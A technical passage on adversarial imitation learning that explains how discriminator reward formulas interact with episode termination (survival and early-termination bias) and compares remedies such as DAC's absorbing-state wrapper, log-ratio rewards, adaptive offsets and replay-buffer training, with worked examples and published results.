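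The log-ratio reward can take either sign, but this doesn't solve the problem. The reward is zero at a perfect match and negative on average before then, because its mean over the learner's own steps is minus a KL divergence, which is positive until the match is perfect. The divergence is largest at the start of training, when even a crude discriminator can distinguish the learner's clumsy behaviour from the expert's. Kostrikov and colleagues observe that, at this stage, agents trained on this reward commonly end their episodes early to avoid further penalties instead of learning to imitate.

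The problem persists in *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*, where Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025) use the log-ratio reward to train simulated road users on recordings of real traffic. A vehicle's episode ends when it collides or leaves the road, so the fastest way to stop the penalties is to crash. They also point out that a better discriminator makes this worse, because it separates real from simulated driving more sharply, which lowers the rewards and weakens the incentive to avoid a collision. Differences in results between two discriminators can therefore reflect differences in the incentive to survive.

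Their experiments also show that adding a constant to the reward is enough to change behaviour. They shifted the rewards so that the average took values from 1 to 39. Higher averages generally reduced collisions and departures from the road. On one of their two datasets, though, averages above 9 made the vehicles' positions less accurate, as survival began to count for more than realism.

Chirra and colleagues saw a similar pattern across two sets of tasks. On simulated robots with episodes fixed at 1,000 steps, the log-ratio reward did slightly better than −log(1 − D). On MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games in which episodes vary in length, the log-ratio reward and log D both did poorly, and the researchers think early termination is the likely reason. Their language-model search, which ran on a game with variable-length episodes, produced an S-shaped reward that is positive everywhere.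 Part of that reward's lead over the log-ratio reward on such games may therefore come from its sign. The sign does not explain its lead over −log(1 − D), which is also positive.

### Rewards from an untrained discriminator

An experimenter can isolate the bias by fixing D at ½ for every state-action pair. The reward is then the same constant everywhere and carries no information about the expert, so anything the agent learns comes from the sign of the constant and the rules for ending an episode.

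Kostrikov and colleagues tried this on Hopper, a one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. With a constant reward of −log(½) at every step, the agent reached returns of around 1,000, about a third of the expert's and more than behavioural cloning achieved with demonstrations. The agent may have learned only to keep its balance, which would score about 1,000 because Hopper's true reward includes a bonus of 1 for each step the robot stays up and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps.

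Jena and colleagues ran the negative version as well, on five small grid worlds from a package called MiniGrid. The positive constant never solved any of them. The negative constant, log(½), gave the following success rates over three training runs with 20 test episodes each:

| Environment | What ends the episode, apart from the time limit | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | reaching the goal | 100% |
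| DoorKey | reaching the goal, which is behind a locked door | 25% |
| GoToDoor | opening any of four doors, of which one is correct | 38% |
| RedBlueDoors | opening the blue door, which is correct only after the red one | 0% |
| DistShift | reaching the goal or touching lava | 65% |

In Empty, the only way to stop the penalties is to complete the task, and the agent did so every time without seeing a demonstration. DoorKey also has just one exit, but the agent must first find a key and open the door, and a constant reward doesn't guide it towards either step. Jena and colleagues attribute the successes in GoToDoor to chance, because the agent heads for the nearest door, which is the right one a quarter of the time. In RedBlueDoors, the quickest exit is always wrong, and the agent never succeeded.

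### What a good score on a survival task means

Hopper is typical of the benchmarks in this field. In five of the ten tasks that Orsini and colleagues used, episodes vary in length and longer episodes indicate better behaviour, because an episode ends early when a robot falls over or a robot hand drops a pen. On these tasks, −log(1 − D) often did best and log D worst. −log(1 − D) had a large advantage when the code ignored the absorbing state, but none when the code included it. Orsini and colleagues infer that, without the absorbing state, much of the learning came from the bias rather than from imitation.

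Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, interprets similar results in the opposite way. Wang trained agents on six tasks with eight reward formulas, using GAIL with PPO and five demonstrations. The table gives normalised returns for four of the formulas, with 1 roughly equal to the expert's level.

| Task | Can end early | −log(1 − D) | Log-ratio | log D | e^D |
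|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | no | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Reacher | no | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Hopper | yes | 1.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| Walker2d | yes | 1.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Ant | yes | 1.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| BipedalWalker | yes | 0.97 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.70 |

Because −log(1 − D) worked on every task, Wang suggests that survival bias may be less widespread than people imagine, and that the opposite bias is the common one. The opposite bias does seem to be the common one, but the results don't show that survival bias is less widespread. Four of the tasks can end early, usually because the agent falls, so survival bias helps there and can't show up as a failure. On the two tasks with fixed-length episodes, where the sign can't matter, the reward formulas score almost the same.

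The agents trained on −log(1 − D) learned more than how to survive. A robot that stands still doesn't reach the expert's score, and the constant reward took Hopper only a third of the way there. The same is true of Ho and Ermon's original results, in which GAIL reached the expert's level on Hopper and also on HalfCheetah, where the bias has no effect. But the walking tasks can't establish that one reward formula leads to better imitation than another. The results for e^D show that a reward can encourage survival without producing good imitation. This reward lies between 1 and 2.72, so the agent receives a large reward for every step, yet it got only about halfway to the expert's score on Hopper and a quarter of the way on Walker2d. Wang also suspects that the guaranteed reward caused these low scores.

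Factors other than the reward's sign also affect behaviour. On BipedalWalker, the log-ratio reward did poorly with PPO but very well with TD3, an off-policy algorithm. An agent can evidently get past the negative rewards of early training under some conditions.

An agent can learn a lot about a task from the rules for ending an episode. One example is Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to touch down between two flags. Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2020), in *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trained GAIL with a positive reward on ten human demonstrations. In the standard game, a crash, a flight out of view or a landing ends the episode, and GAIL scored 258, slightly above the human's 254. When they changed the rules so that only a landing ended the episode, GAIL scored −7 with the same demonstrations and reward formula. In the standard game, the agent had learned not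 to crash because a crash stopped it from collecting more reward.

Wang and colleagues also tried a version in which only the time limit ended an episode. The agent sometimes hovered at the landing site, which they call survival bias. But every episode in that version had the same length, so the sign of the reward can't explain the hovering. The demonstrations may simply have contained few examples of a spacecraft at rest on the ground.

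Freire and colleagues built two tasks to detect the bias. Both have the same three states, and the agent can either move back and forth between two of them for up to ten steps or go to the third, which ends the episode. Every step is worth +1 in one task, so the expert stays, and −1 in the other, so the expert leaves. An unbiased imitator should do well on both. Of three public implementations of GAIL, two matched the expert on the +1 task and did worse than random on the −1 task. The third did the opposite. Each program received 500,000 expert steps, as many as it took itself, so a shortage of data can't explain these failures. Someone who compared these programs only on a walking task would have concluded that two of them were good imitators and the third was not.

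The obvious precaution is to test on episodes of fixed length. An early example is *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which is about agents that learn from people's judgements of their behaviour. Its experiments contain no variable-length episodes, because the rules for ending an episode would have revealed information about the task. Simulated robots that fell over received a penalty and carried on, and in Atari games the agent got no signal when it lost a life or the game restarted.

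The documentation of imitation, a widely used software library for these algorithms, makes the same recommendation in stronger terms. It cites CartPole, in which the episode ends when a pole falls, and MountainCar, in which it ends when a car reaches the top of a hill. An agent can solve either task by learning only the sign of the reward. By default the library therefore stops with an error if a user trains GAIL or AIRL on episodes of variable length. Behavioural cloning is exempt because it learns from individual transitions and can't exploit the end of an episode.

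Chirra and colleagues used fixed episodes for the simulated robots but not for MinAtar, where fixed episodes made performance significantly worse. The library's documentation also allows an exception for tasks in which the rule for ending an episode reveals little compared with what the agent has to learn. One example is teaching a robot to solve a Rubik's cube when the episode ends if the robot falls over.

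## Ways to correct reward bias

The bias disappears if every episode has the same length, and some researchers train their agents that way. In their paper on the *imitation* software library, Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022) used versions of Hopper, Ant and Walker in which the episode continues until the time limit even if the robot falls. GAIL came close to the expert on all three. AIRL matched the expert on Hopper but scored 722 on Walker, against the expert's 2,673, and −110 on Ant, against the expert's 2,408. Episodes couldn't end early in these tests, so termination bias can't explain every failure of methods that use the log-ratio reward, such as AIRL.

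Fixed-length episodes require control over the environment. A physical robot that has fallen usually can't carry on, and a task that normally ends on success would need demonstrations of what to do afterwards. The other remedies change the rewards instead of the episodes.

### The absorbing-state wrapper

Kostrikov and colleagues' algorithm, Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), replaces the automatic zero after the end of an episode with a reward learned from the demonstrations. It does this in four steps:

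1. Add an indicator dimension to every state. It is 0 in ordinary states. The absorbing state has a 1 there and a 0 in every other dimension.
2. When an episode ends, record the absorbing state as the state that follows the last action. Then append one more transition, from the absorbing state to itself. Do this for the expert's episodes and the learner's.
3. Train the discriminator on the extended episodes, so that it also produces a reward r_a for the absorbing state.
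4. Bootstrap through the end of the episode, which means estimating the value of the last step from the value of the state that follows it, as at any other step.

For the last action, the Bellman equation then reads Q(s_T, a_T) = r(s_T, a_T) + γQ(absorbing), where Q(absorbing) = r_a + γQ(absorbing). Solving the second equation gives a closed form for the value of the last step:

r(s_T, a_T) + γ r_a / (1 − γ).

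A program could use this formula directly instead of learning a value for the absorbing state. Kostrikov and colleagues tried this and found it much less stable. A likely reason is the factor γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 at γ = 0.99. If the discriminator's output for the absorbing state changes by 0.1, the target for the last step immediately changes by 9.9, while a learned value would make that change gradually over many updates.

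The wrapper works because it makes every episode infinitely long. A constant c in the reward then adds c/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy, however early its episodes would otherwise end, so it can't change which policy is best.

### The three-state task with an absorbing state

In the three-state task, the looper outscored the expert under the reward −log(1 − D), with 2.06 against 1.68. The discriminator in that calculation had never seen the absorbing state. With the absorbing state included and γ = 0.9, the occupancies from the first section give these rewards:

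| State and action | D | −log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|
| s1, go to s2 | 0.356 | 0.440 |
| s2, back to s1 | 0 | 0 |
| s2, go to goal | 0.552 | 0.804 |
| Absorbing state | 0.552 | 0.804 |

The expert enters the absorbing state at t = 2 and collects 0.804 at every step from then on, which is worth 0.81/0.1 = 8.1 times 0.804 at the start. The looper enters it at t = 4, which reduces the factor to 6.561. The returns are

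- expert: 0.440 + 0.9 × 0.804 + 8.1 × 0.804 = 7.68
- looper: 1.81 × 0.440 + 0 + 0.729 × 0.804 + 6.561 × 0.804 = 6.66.

An agent that loops forever gets only 2.32. The reward is still never negative, but it now ranks the three agents correctly because delaying the end of an episode no longer earns extra reward.

The ranking also holds once the learner has matched the expert, which is when the unwrapped reward made looping attractive again. If D is ½ on everything the expert does, including staying in the absorbing state, the expert's return is 6.93, and one detour through s1 lowers the return to 6.31.

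DAC trains its discriminator on transitions sampled without discounting, and each episode contributes only one transition from the absorbing state to itself. That state therefore makes up a third of the expert's data, instead of its exact occupancy of 81%. The difference is harmless in this task because the expert would still earn more than the looper, 9.43 compared with 8.25.

The wrapper helps with negative rewards in the same way. In the earlier ledge example, a learner that had matched the expert could escape a penalty of 0.69 per step by taking a single penalty of 10. With the wrapper and γ = 0.99, the penalty of 0.69 per step continues after the fall. The total discounted penalty is then 69.3 for following the expert and 78.6 for walking off the ledge, no matter how much of the path remains.

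### Why a time limit is not an ending

An episode can also stop because it reaches a time limit. The software usually resets simulated walking robots after 1,000 steps, and a robot still on its feet at that point would have kept walking. DAC's pseudocode therefore wraps an episode only if its last state is a true terminal state.

Suppose an expert walks until the 1,000-step time limit and a learner falls after 20 steps. With correct wrapping, only the learner reaches the absorbing state, so the log-ratio reward there is the lowest the code allows, such as −10. If the code also wraps the expert's episodes, the absorbing state makes up one in 1,001 of the expert's pairs and one in 21 of the learner's, so the reward there is log(21/1,001), or about −3.9. This reward rises towards zero as the learner's episodes get longer, so the penalty for falling shrinks as the learner improves.

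A similar mistake can corrupt the value function. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that a program should leave the next state's value out of the target only when the environment itself ends the episode. Otherwise, an agent that can't observe the time remaining receives conflicting targets for the same state. With a reward of 0.69 per step and γ = 0.99, the target is about 69 on most visits but 0.69 when time runs out, and the agent learns some average of the two.

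The average depends on how often the agent is in that state when time runs out, which changes with its behaviour, so old transitions in a replay buffer become misleading. In a grid world with a limit of 200 steps, Pardo and colleagues found that Q-learning, a standard off-policy method, got worse quickly as the buffer grew. Once they bootstrapped at time-outs, buffer size made almost no difference. Because DAC relies on a replay buffer, it must distinguish time-outs from true terminations in its value function as well as in its discriminator.

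The correction also helps on the usual benchmarks. Pardo and colleagues trained a Hopper agent in episodes of 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant improvements from the same change, particularly on Ant and HalfCheetah, where agents reach the time limit more easily. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the correction as standard off-policy practice.

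When a time limit is part of the task, as in a race to cover the most ground in a fixed time, Pardo and colleagues add the remaining time to the state. Their Hopper then learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance. An imitator of such an expert would also need to observe the remaining time, since the same posture calls for hopping earlier in the episode and diving just before the end.

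### DAC's tests of the wrapper

Kostrikov and colleagues tested the wrapper on the two robot-arm tasks where −log(1 − D) had failed completely. With the same 600 human demonstrations, which were noisy and probably suboptimal, DAC quickly learned both tasks.

The comparison may not isolate the effect of the wrapper. DAC's pseudocode uses the log-ratio reward, so if the robot-arm experiments followed it, they changed both the reward formula and the treatment of episode endings. Either way, the result shows that the demonstrations contained enough information for the task and that the earlier failure came from the rewards.

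In a second experiment, Kostrikov and colleagues tested the log-ratio reward by combining AIRL's discriminator with TD3 and training agents with and without a learned reward for the absorbing state. The agents without the learned reward failed, which the researchers attribute to early termination.

In a much larger study, Orsini and colleagues also found the absorbing state crucial when episodes vary in length. Methods that compute a reward from a learned value function, such as LS-IQ and CSIL, need their own corrections.

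### The log-ratio reward as a rival remedy

Jena and colleagues propose a simpler correction: use the log-ratio reward without changing how the end of an episode is handled. They call this reward neutral because it can be positive or negative. For their proof, they reuse their ideal discriminator, which gives a reward of R for the expert's action, but any other action now gets −R instead of 0.

Take the looping agent from their earlier argument, which leaves the expert's path just before the last step and then alternates between wrong and expert actions. From that point the expert earns R, while the looper earns

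−R + γR − γ²R + … = −R/(1 + γ).

This is negative for every γ, so looping never pays. Each wrong action costs more than the next expert action earns back.

An agent that ends the episode early must deviate from the expert's actions to do so. It receives −R at a step where the expert receives R and gives up any rewards on the rest of the path, so its return is again lower than the expert's.

The log-ratio reward handles the three-state task without an absorbing state. When the looper is the learner and the logit is clipped at −10, the reward is 0 for going from s1 to s2, −10 for turning back and 0.69 for going to the goal. The expert's return is 0.62 and the looper's is −8.49.

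Jena and colleagues then trained agents on the five MiniGrid tasks described earlier, using PPO and 1,000 expert episodes of about ten steps each. The table gives the success rates.

| Task | −log(1 − D) | log D | DAC | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DoorKey | 0% | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| GoToDoor | 0% | 93% | 26% | 97% |
| RedBlueDoors | 0% | 83% | 70% | 91% |
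| DistShift | 0% | 85% | 76% | 97% |

With −log(1 − D), the agents' episodes ran to the time limit in every task, as expected from survival bias. The log-ratio reward did at least as well as every alternative, but its lead over log D is small. Each figure is based on 60 episodes, so the gap in GoToDoor is about two episodes, and each average covers only three separate training runs.

### Where the two remedies disagree

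Jena and colleagues' proof assumes that the agent can always choose an action that gives a reward of R. This is nearly true in a small grid world, where an agent has a few discrete actions and one of them is exactly what the expert would do. It is false for an untrained walking robot, which has to set the torques of several joints at once and almost never acts as the expert would.

Suppose such a robot receives a reward of −2 at every step. If it falls on the first step, its return is −2. If it staggers for 100 steps, its return at γ = 0.99 is about −127. Falling immediately therefore gives a higher return, even though the reward is "neutral" and the discriminator is accurate.

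With the wrapper, falling at once becomes worse than staggering on. If the expert's demonstrations end only at the time limit, the expert never visits the absorbing state, and the learner receives a reward of −10 at every step after a fall. Falling at once then gives a return of −992, while staggering for 100 steps before falling gives −493, so the robot has a reason to stay up long enough to learn.

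This explains why the log-ratio reward did well in MiniGrid but scored zero with PPO on Hopper and Walker2d in Wang's experiments, which had no absorbing state. It also fits DAC's ablation. The reward's successes come from tasks where expert behaviour is easy to find by trial and error, so they don't show that it is unbiased.

One of Jena and colleagues' three objections to DAC is that its wrapper modifies the environment, which may be impossible if the environment is a closed program or a physical machine. This objection is weak, because DAC's pseudocode adds the absorbing transitions to episodes that have already been recorded. This only requires knowing whether each episode truly ended.

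They also suspect that DAC needs more training because the learner also has to match the absorbing state. In their tests, DAC did learn more slowly than the other versions of GAIL. But they had reimplemented it as an on-policy method to make the comparison fair, so the result applies to the wrapper combined with PPO. The original DAC reuses old data and might behave differently.

Their most serious objection is that DAC uses the same absorbing state for every way a task can end. If the agent must choose between a right door and a wrong one, it collects the same reward forever after opening either, and only the reward for the final action differs. With the reward −log(1 − D) at a perfect match and γ = 0.99, the discounted return is 69.3 for the right door and 68.6 for the wrong one, a difference of 1%.

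Before the match, the difference can have the wrong sign. Suppose the agent is ten steps from the right door and could open a wrong one immediately. The expert's actions pay B, the wrong action pays 0, and the absorbing state pays A. The right door gives the higher return only if

B(1 − γ^10) > A(γ − γ^10),

which at γ = 0.99 means that A must be less than about 1.12 times B. An agent that has been finishing too rarely will see a higher A than that, since the discriminator then associates the absorbing state with the expert, and the nearest door becomes the best choice.

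The error should correct itself if the discriminator adapts quickly enough. An agent that opens wrong doors reaches the absorbing state too early and spends more time there than the expert does, which lowers A. In practice this correction may be too late or too weak. DAC's 26% in GoToDoor is almost exactly what an agent would score by always opening the nearest of the four doors.

The results on RedBlueDoors are more favourable to DAC, which succeeded 70% of the time even though the quickest exit there is always wrong. So the shared absorbing state makes it harder, but not impossible, to learn which ending is right. Giving each kind of ending its own absorbing state would let the discriminator score them separately, but it would require knowing how each episode ended.

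The two remedies can also be combined. DAC's pseudocode uses the log-ratio reward inside the wrapper, as does the best overall configuration that Orsini and colleagues found.

### Adding an offset to the reward

A cruder correction is to add a positive constant to the log-ratio reward, so that the average reward per step is positive instead of negative. Konstantinidis and colleagues use this kind of correction in driving simulation. An earlier model, GraphAIRL, used a fixed offset of 5. With a fixed offset, the incentive to avoid a crash still depends on how sharply the discriminator separates expert behavior from the policy's.

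Their adaptive offset removes this dependence. In training epoch n it is

c(n) = r_target − r_mean(n),

where r_mean(n) is the average log-ratio reward over the simulated road users' own steps. The average reward after the correction is always r_target, which the experimenter chooses. The offset is largest when the discriminator can easily recognise the simulated traffic, and this is also when the urge to crash would be strongest.

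They trained GraphAIRL both ways, with seven runs each, on two datasets of real traffic. Position error is the distance between a simulated road user and the real one after ten seconds.

| Dataset | Offset | Vehicles that collide | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScenario | fixed at 5 | 1.09% | 7.86 m |
| DeepScenario | adaptive, target 9 | 0.67% | 7.79 m |
| INTERACTION | fixed at 5 | 1.38% | 8.51 m |
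| INTERACTION | adaptive, target 33 | 0.70% | 9.05 m |

Collisions fell by about 40% on one dataset and by half on the other, while the position error barely changed on DeepScenario and grew on INTERACTION. The adaptive versions also gave larger rewards of 9 and 33 per step, while a fixed offset of 5 added to a negative average gives less than 5. Some or all of the improvement may therefore come from the size of the bonus rather than from its adapting to the discriminator. A clearer benefit of the method is that researchers can compare two discriminators without also changing the incentive to survive.

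In the simulation used by Konstantinidis and colleagues, the reward offset stops at a collision, so it rewards survival whatever the demonstrations contain. They say that the offset encourages survival without changing which behaviour is optimal for the discriminator, but that would be true only if it continued after the episode ended, as in an absorbing state. Rewarding survival is reasonable in their simulation because every early ending is a failure.

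The same offset could keep an agent from finishing a task that it is supposed to finish. Suppose a learner has matched the expert in the three-state task, with γ = 0.9 and no absorbing state. With an offset of c, each of the expert's two steps gives a reward of c, for a return of 1.9c. Looping forever gives 10c minus the maximum penalty of 10 at every second step, which totals 47.4 after discounting. Looping therefore has the higher return when c exceeds 5.85. The fixed offset of 5 is just below this threshold, but both adaptive targets are above it.

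### Changing the shape of the reward

Several studies have looked for a better reward formula without changing how episodes end. Wang compared eight formulas, three of which (D, D² and the square root of D) always lie between 0 and 1. These three did about as well as −log(1 − D) on every task, with normalised returns from 0.90 to 1.11. The formula −1/D, which is always negative, matched the expert on HalfCheetah and came close on Reacher, both of which have fixed-length episodes, but it scored almost zero on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant.

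The sign of the reward thus predicts most of Wang's results, and its exact shape matters much less. The exception is e^D, which guarantees a large reward because it acts like D with an offset of 1. At a log-ratio of −2, e^D is still at 41% of its maximum, while D is at 12%.

By contrast, the formula that Chirra and colleagues found by computer search gives almost no reward for near-random behaviour. It equals sigmoid(ℓ) × sigmoid(2ℓ), and they tested the two factors separately on the simplified Space Invaders game. The product did best, followed by sigmoid(2ℓ) and then sigmoid(ℓ), which is D.

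The advantage depends on the rest of the training setup. The table compares average normalised returns over three MinAtar games under different ways of regularising the discriminator (keeping it from fitting its data too closely).

| Regularisation of the discriminator | Searched formula | −log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Weight decay | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.61 | 0.73 |
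| Spectral normalisation | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.85 | 0.73 |

The searched formula wins in three cases out of five, including the gradient penalty, which Chirra and colleagues used during the search.

Changing the shape of the reward function can reduce the bonus for surviving while behaving badly, but if the reward is positive for good behaviour, the agent still gains by prolonging that behaviour. When the agent matches the expert perfectly, the formula found by search gives a reward of 0.25 per step. In the three-state task without an absorbing state, this makes looping better than finishing, as −log(1 − D) also does, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which behaviour earns more. These studies did not expose the problem because none of their tasks with variable-length episodes required the agent to finish quickly.

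### Which remedy suits which task

The choice of correction depends on what the end of an episode means. The table assumes that the code treats time limits correctly and that the log-ratio reward and the offset are used without an absorbing state.

| Type of task | Absorbing-state wrapper | Log-ratio reward alone | Positive offset or positive reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival: every early ending is a failure, as when a robot falls | Suitable; removes the incentive to fall early | Risky; untrained agents may end episodes to avoid penalties | Works, but the bonus for surviving can hide poor imitation |
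| Single goal: the only true ending is success | Suitable; solved both robot-arm tasks | Worked in Empty and DoorKey | Unsuitable; the agent may loop or stall |
| Several endings, some of them wrong | Uncertain; 26% to 76% success in an on-policy version | Best results so far, 91% to 97%, but only in small grid worlds | Unsuitable; the agent may avoid the right ending along with the wrong ones |

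## Training the discriminator from a replay buffer

GAIL uses each transition for one policy update and then discards it, which is largely why it needs millions of environment steps. Besides using the absorbing-state wrapper, Kostrikov and colleagues' algorithm, DAC, keeps the agent's experience in a replay buffer and trains both the policy and the discriminator on samples from it.

### The DAC training loop

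DAC has two buffers. One holds the expert's transitions and never changes. The other is the replay buffer, which starts empty. Each round has three steps:

1. Run the current policy for one episode, wrap the episode if it truly ended, and add its transitions to the replay buffer.
2. Update the discriminator as many times as the episode had steps. Each update takes a small random batch from each buffer, then raises D on the expert's pairs and lowers it on the learner's.
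3. Update the policy the same number of times with TD3. Each update takes a batch from the replay buffer and computes its rewards, log D − log(1 − D), with the latest discriminator.

TD3 trains two neural networks, Q_1 and Q_2, to estimate the Q-function. Both aim at the target

r(s, a) + γ min(Q_1(s′, a′), Q_2(s′, a′)),

where a′ is the current policy's action in s′. The minimum counteracts the tendency of Q-learning to overestimate values. The policy then shifts towards actions with a higher estimated value.

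An old transition is as useful here as a new one, because the environment's response to an action doesn't depend on which policy chose it, and the target takes the next action from the current policy. Only the reward goes out of date as the discriminator changes, so DAC recomputes rewards for every batch.

The discriminator needs more protection. After a 1,000-step episode it goes through 1,000 updates, all with the same few hundred expert pairs, so it can easily memorise them. DAC therefore adds a gradient penalty to the discriminator's loss:

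λ(‖∇D(x̂)‖ − k)²,

where x̂ is a random blend of an expert pair and a learner pair, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and k is usually 0 or 1. The penalty keeps D from changing abruptly between similar pairs.

### The comparison with GAIL

Kostrikov and colleagues copied Ho and Ermon's setup on the MuJoCo tasks, with four subsampled demonstrations. They trained each method with ten random seeds and tested the policies over ten episodes without exploration noise. On average, DAC needed about a tenth as many environment steps as GAIL to reach a comparable return. Within the first million steps, it did better than GAIL on every task.

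The tenfold saving can't be attributed to replay alone, because DAC also differs from the GAIL baseline in its policy optimiser, gradient penalty and treatment of episode endings. Later experiments varied some of these separately.

### A mixture of past policies

Old transitions are harmless to TD3, but they change what the discriminator estimates. Suppose the buffer holds equal amounts of data from N policies. Leaving aside that DAC samples without discounting, the buffer's distribution is the average

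d^R = (1/N) Σ_n d^{π_n},

and the optimal discriminator becomes d^E/(d^E + d^R). The log-ratio reward is then log(d^E/d^R), with the buffer's distribution in place of the current policy's. The policy's expected return under this reward is

[D_KL(d^π‖d^R) − D_KL(d^π‖d^E)] / (1 − γ).

The first term is a bonus for behaving differently from the buffer, and the second is the intended objective. In on-policy training, d^R equals d^π, so the bonus is zero.

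The bonus can lead a policy away from the expert. Suppose an expert passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, but early policies went left in 60% of the passes stored in the buffer. The reward is log(0.5/0.6) = −0.18 for going left and log(0.5/0.4) = 0.22 for going right. A learner that already matches the expert earns 0.02 on average, but it would earn 0.22 by always going right. If it does, the buffer drifts back towards an even split. Once the split is even, the buffer matches the expert and both rewards are zero, so nothing pushes the learner to change even though it now always goes right.

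This failure requires an expert that varies its behaviour. In the three-state task, the expert never turns back at s2, so an average of several policies can match it only if none of them turns back. In this task, the problem is instead that old mistakes stay in the buffer. Suppose γ = 0.9, and half the data comes from the looper and half from a learner that has since matched the expert. The reward for going from s1 to s2 is then −0.34, because the looper took that step too often. The rewards for going to the goal and for staying in the absorbing state are both 0.10. These rewards still rank the expert's behaviour above looping, but they don't settle at zero as they would in on-policy training.

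The standard correction is importance sampling, which weights each stored pair by how much more often the current policy visits it than the buffer does. The discriminator then maximises

E_{d^E}[log D] + E_{d^R}[(d^π/d^R) log(1 − D)].

The weight cancels d^R and restores the on-policy objective exactly. But estimating the ratio d^π/d^R is as hard as the discriminator's own problem, and requires fresh data from the current policy. The weights can also be very uneven. If the buffer holds equal data from 1,000 policies and only the newest one has reached some region, each pair from that region gets a weight of 1,000, and a few pairs then dominate the update. Because of these difficulties, Kostrikov and colleagues left the weights out, and they report that the algorithm works well without them. ValueDICE instead rewrites the objective so that it needs no samples from the current policy.

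### How much old data is safe

Convergence proofs for adversarial imitation had relied on fresh data for each reward update, so they did not cover DAC's shortcut. In *Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees*, Chen, Giammarino and colleagues (2024) give a convergence guarantee for a simplified off-policy algorithm. They consider tasks with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, and assume unlimited expert data. In each of K rounds, the algorithm collects B new episodes and adjusts a table of rewards by a gradient step that compares the expert with the average of the N most recent policies. It then updates the policy with a penalty for moving far from the previous one.

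The proof depends on that penalty, which keeps consecutive policies within a distance proportional to 1/√K. A policy from N rounds ago therefore differs from the current one by at most about N/√K. Policies that take similar actions also have similar occupancies, so the old data has nearly the same distribution as data from the current policy.

The proof bounds the regret, which is the gap between the expert's and the learner's returns, added up over all rounds, under whichever reward makes the total largest. Per round, and apart from constants and logarithms, two terms of the bound depend on N:

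- H²A(N − 1)/√K, the error from using old data
- √(H³SA/(BNK)), the sampling error, which falls as the amount of data grows.

The first term goes to zero with more training as long as N grows more slowly than √K. Balancing the two terms gives a best N of roughly (S/(HAB))^(1/3), so the bound implies that more reuse is better in environments with many states and less is better in long tasks.

Chen and colleagues also prove that the mixture is itself the occupancy measure of some single policy. The flow condition is linear, so an average of occupancy measures satisfies it too. The discriminator has N times as much data about that single policy as it would have about the current one.

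Their experiments isolate the effect of replay on the discriminator, because the on-policy version (N = 1) used the same policy updates as the others. In empty MiniGrid rooms with four hand-made demonstrations, N = 32 matched the expert after about 1,000 environment steps in all three room sizes. With N = 1, training took all 10,000 steps in the 3×3 room and had not converged by then in the 5×5 and 9×9 rooms. On three MuJoCo tasks, every N above 1 did better than N = 1, but very large values did not improve results significantly further.

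Chen and colleagues consider the MiniGrid results consistent with their theory because small values of N did worse as the rooms grew, but the agreement is only qualitative. The 9×9 room has 81 states, 5 actions and 27 steps, so S/(HA) is 0.6 and the formula gives a best N below 1. Hidden constants could raise that number, but the worst-case bound doesn't explain why N = 32 worked so well.

The guarantee doesn't cover DAC either. DAC samples from its whole replay buffer, so N is close to K, and its neural networks don't satisfy the limit on policy changes. Chen and colleagues say that N = K also works in practice and that a proof would need a sharper analysis.

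A related algorithm, from *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025), uses data from every past policy and retains a guarantee. Each past policy contributes a loss equal to the reward collected in its episode minus the expert's average reward. The algorithm chooses the next reward function with a no-regret method, whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed reward function in hindsight. Each loss is linear in the reward, so their sum compares the expert with an equal mixture of all past policies, much as DAC's buffer does.

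The difference is that Li and colleagues return a policy drawn at random from all the rounds, while DAC returns the latest one. In the obstacle example, a random draw from the policies in an evenly split buffer would go left as often as the expert does. Their algorithm also plans with a learned model of the environment, so its guarantee doesn't transfer to DAC. But the guarantee suggests that the risk comes as much from keeping only the last policy as from the old data.

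### Half a million agents

Orsini and colleagues tested many of DAC's choices in the largest experiment on adversarial imitation. They built one program with more than 50 adjustable settings and ran it on ten tasks. Five were MuJoCo walking tasks with demonstrations from trained controllers. The other five used a simulated five-fingered hand. One was turning a pen, with demonstrations from a controller. Opening a door and hammering a nail each counted as two tasks, one with a controller's demonstrations and one with a person's. Each task had 11 subsampled demonstrations.

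Orsini and colleagues first trained more than 120,000 agents, choosing values for 57 settings at random. After removing the clearly bad options, they trained more than 250,000 agents with 43 settings, then ran several smaller experiments. They scored each agent by its average return over ten evaluations during training, which favours agents that learn quickly. They judged each option by the 95th percentile of the scores of all agents that used it, which is about what the best of 13 random configurations would reach. Because the other settings varied too, an option couldn't score best merely by suiting one particular setup.

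TD3 did about as well as SAC, which adds a bonus for random actions, and D4PG, which predicts a distribution of returns. All three are off-policy and needed far fewer environment steps than PPO. This supports the view that much of DAC's sample efficiency comes from updating the policy off-policy.

The buffer results also support DAC. The discriminator did best with the largest possible store of learner transitions, and on most tasks performance was better when nothing was ever erased from the policy's buffer. This partly conflicts with the experiments of Chen and colleagues, in which large N stopped helping, but neither study found that keeping everything did serious damage. Orsini and colleagues also found that one batch of updates per environment step, which is DAC's schedule, worked best for most batch sizes. Processing eight batches at once cut training time by a factor of two to three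 with almost no loss in performance.

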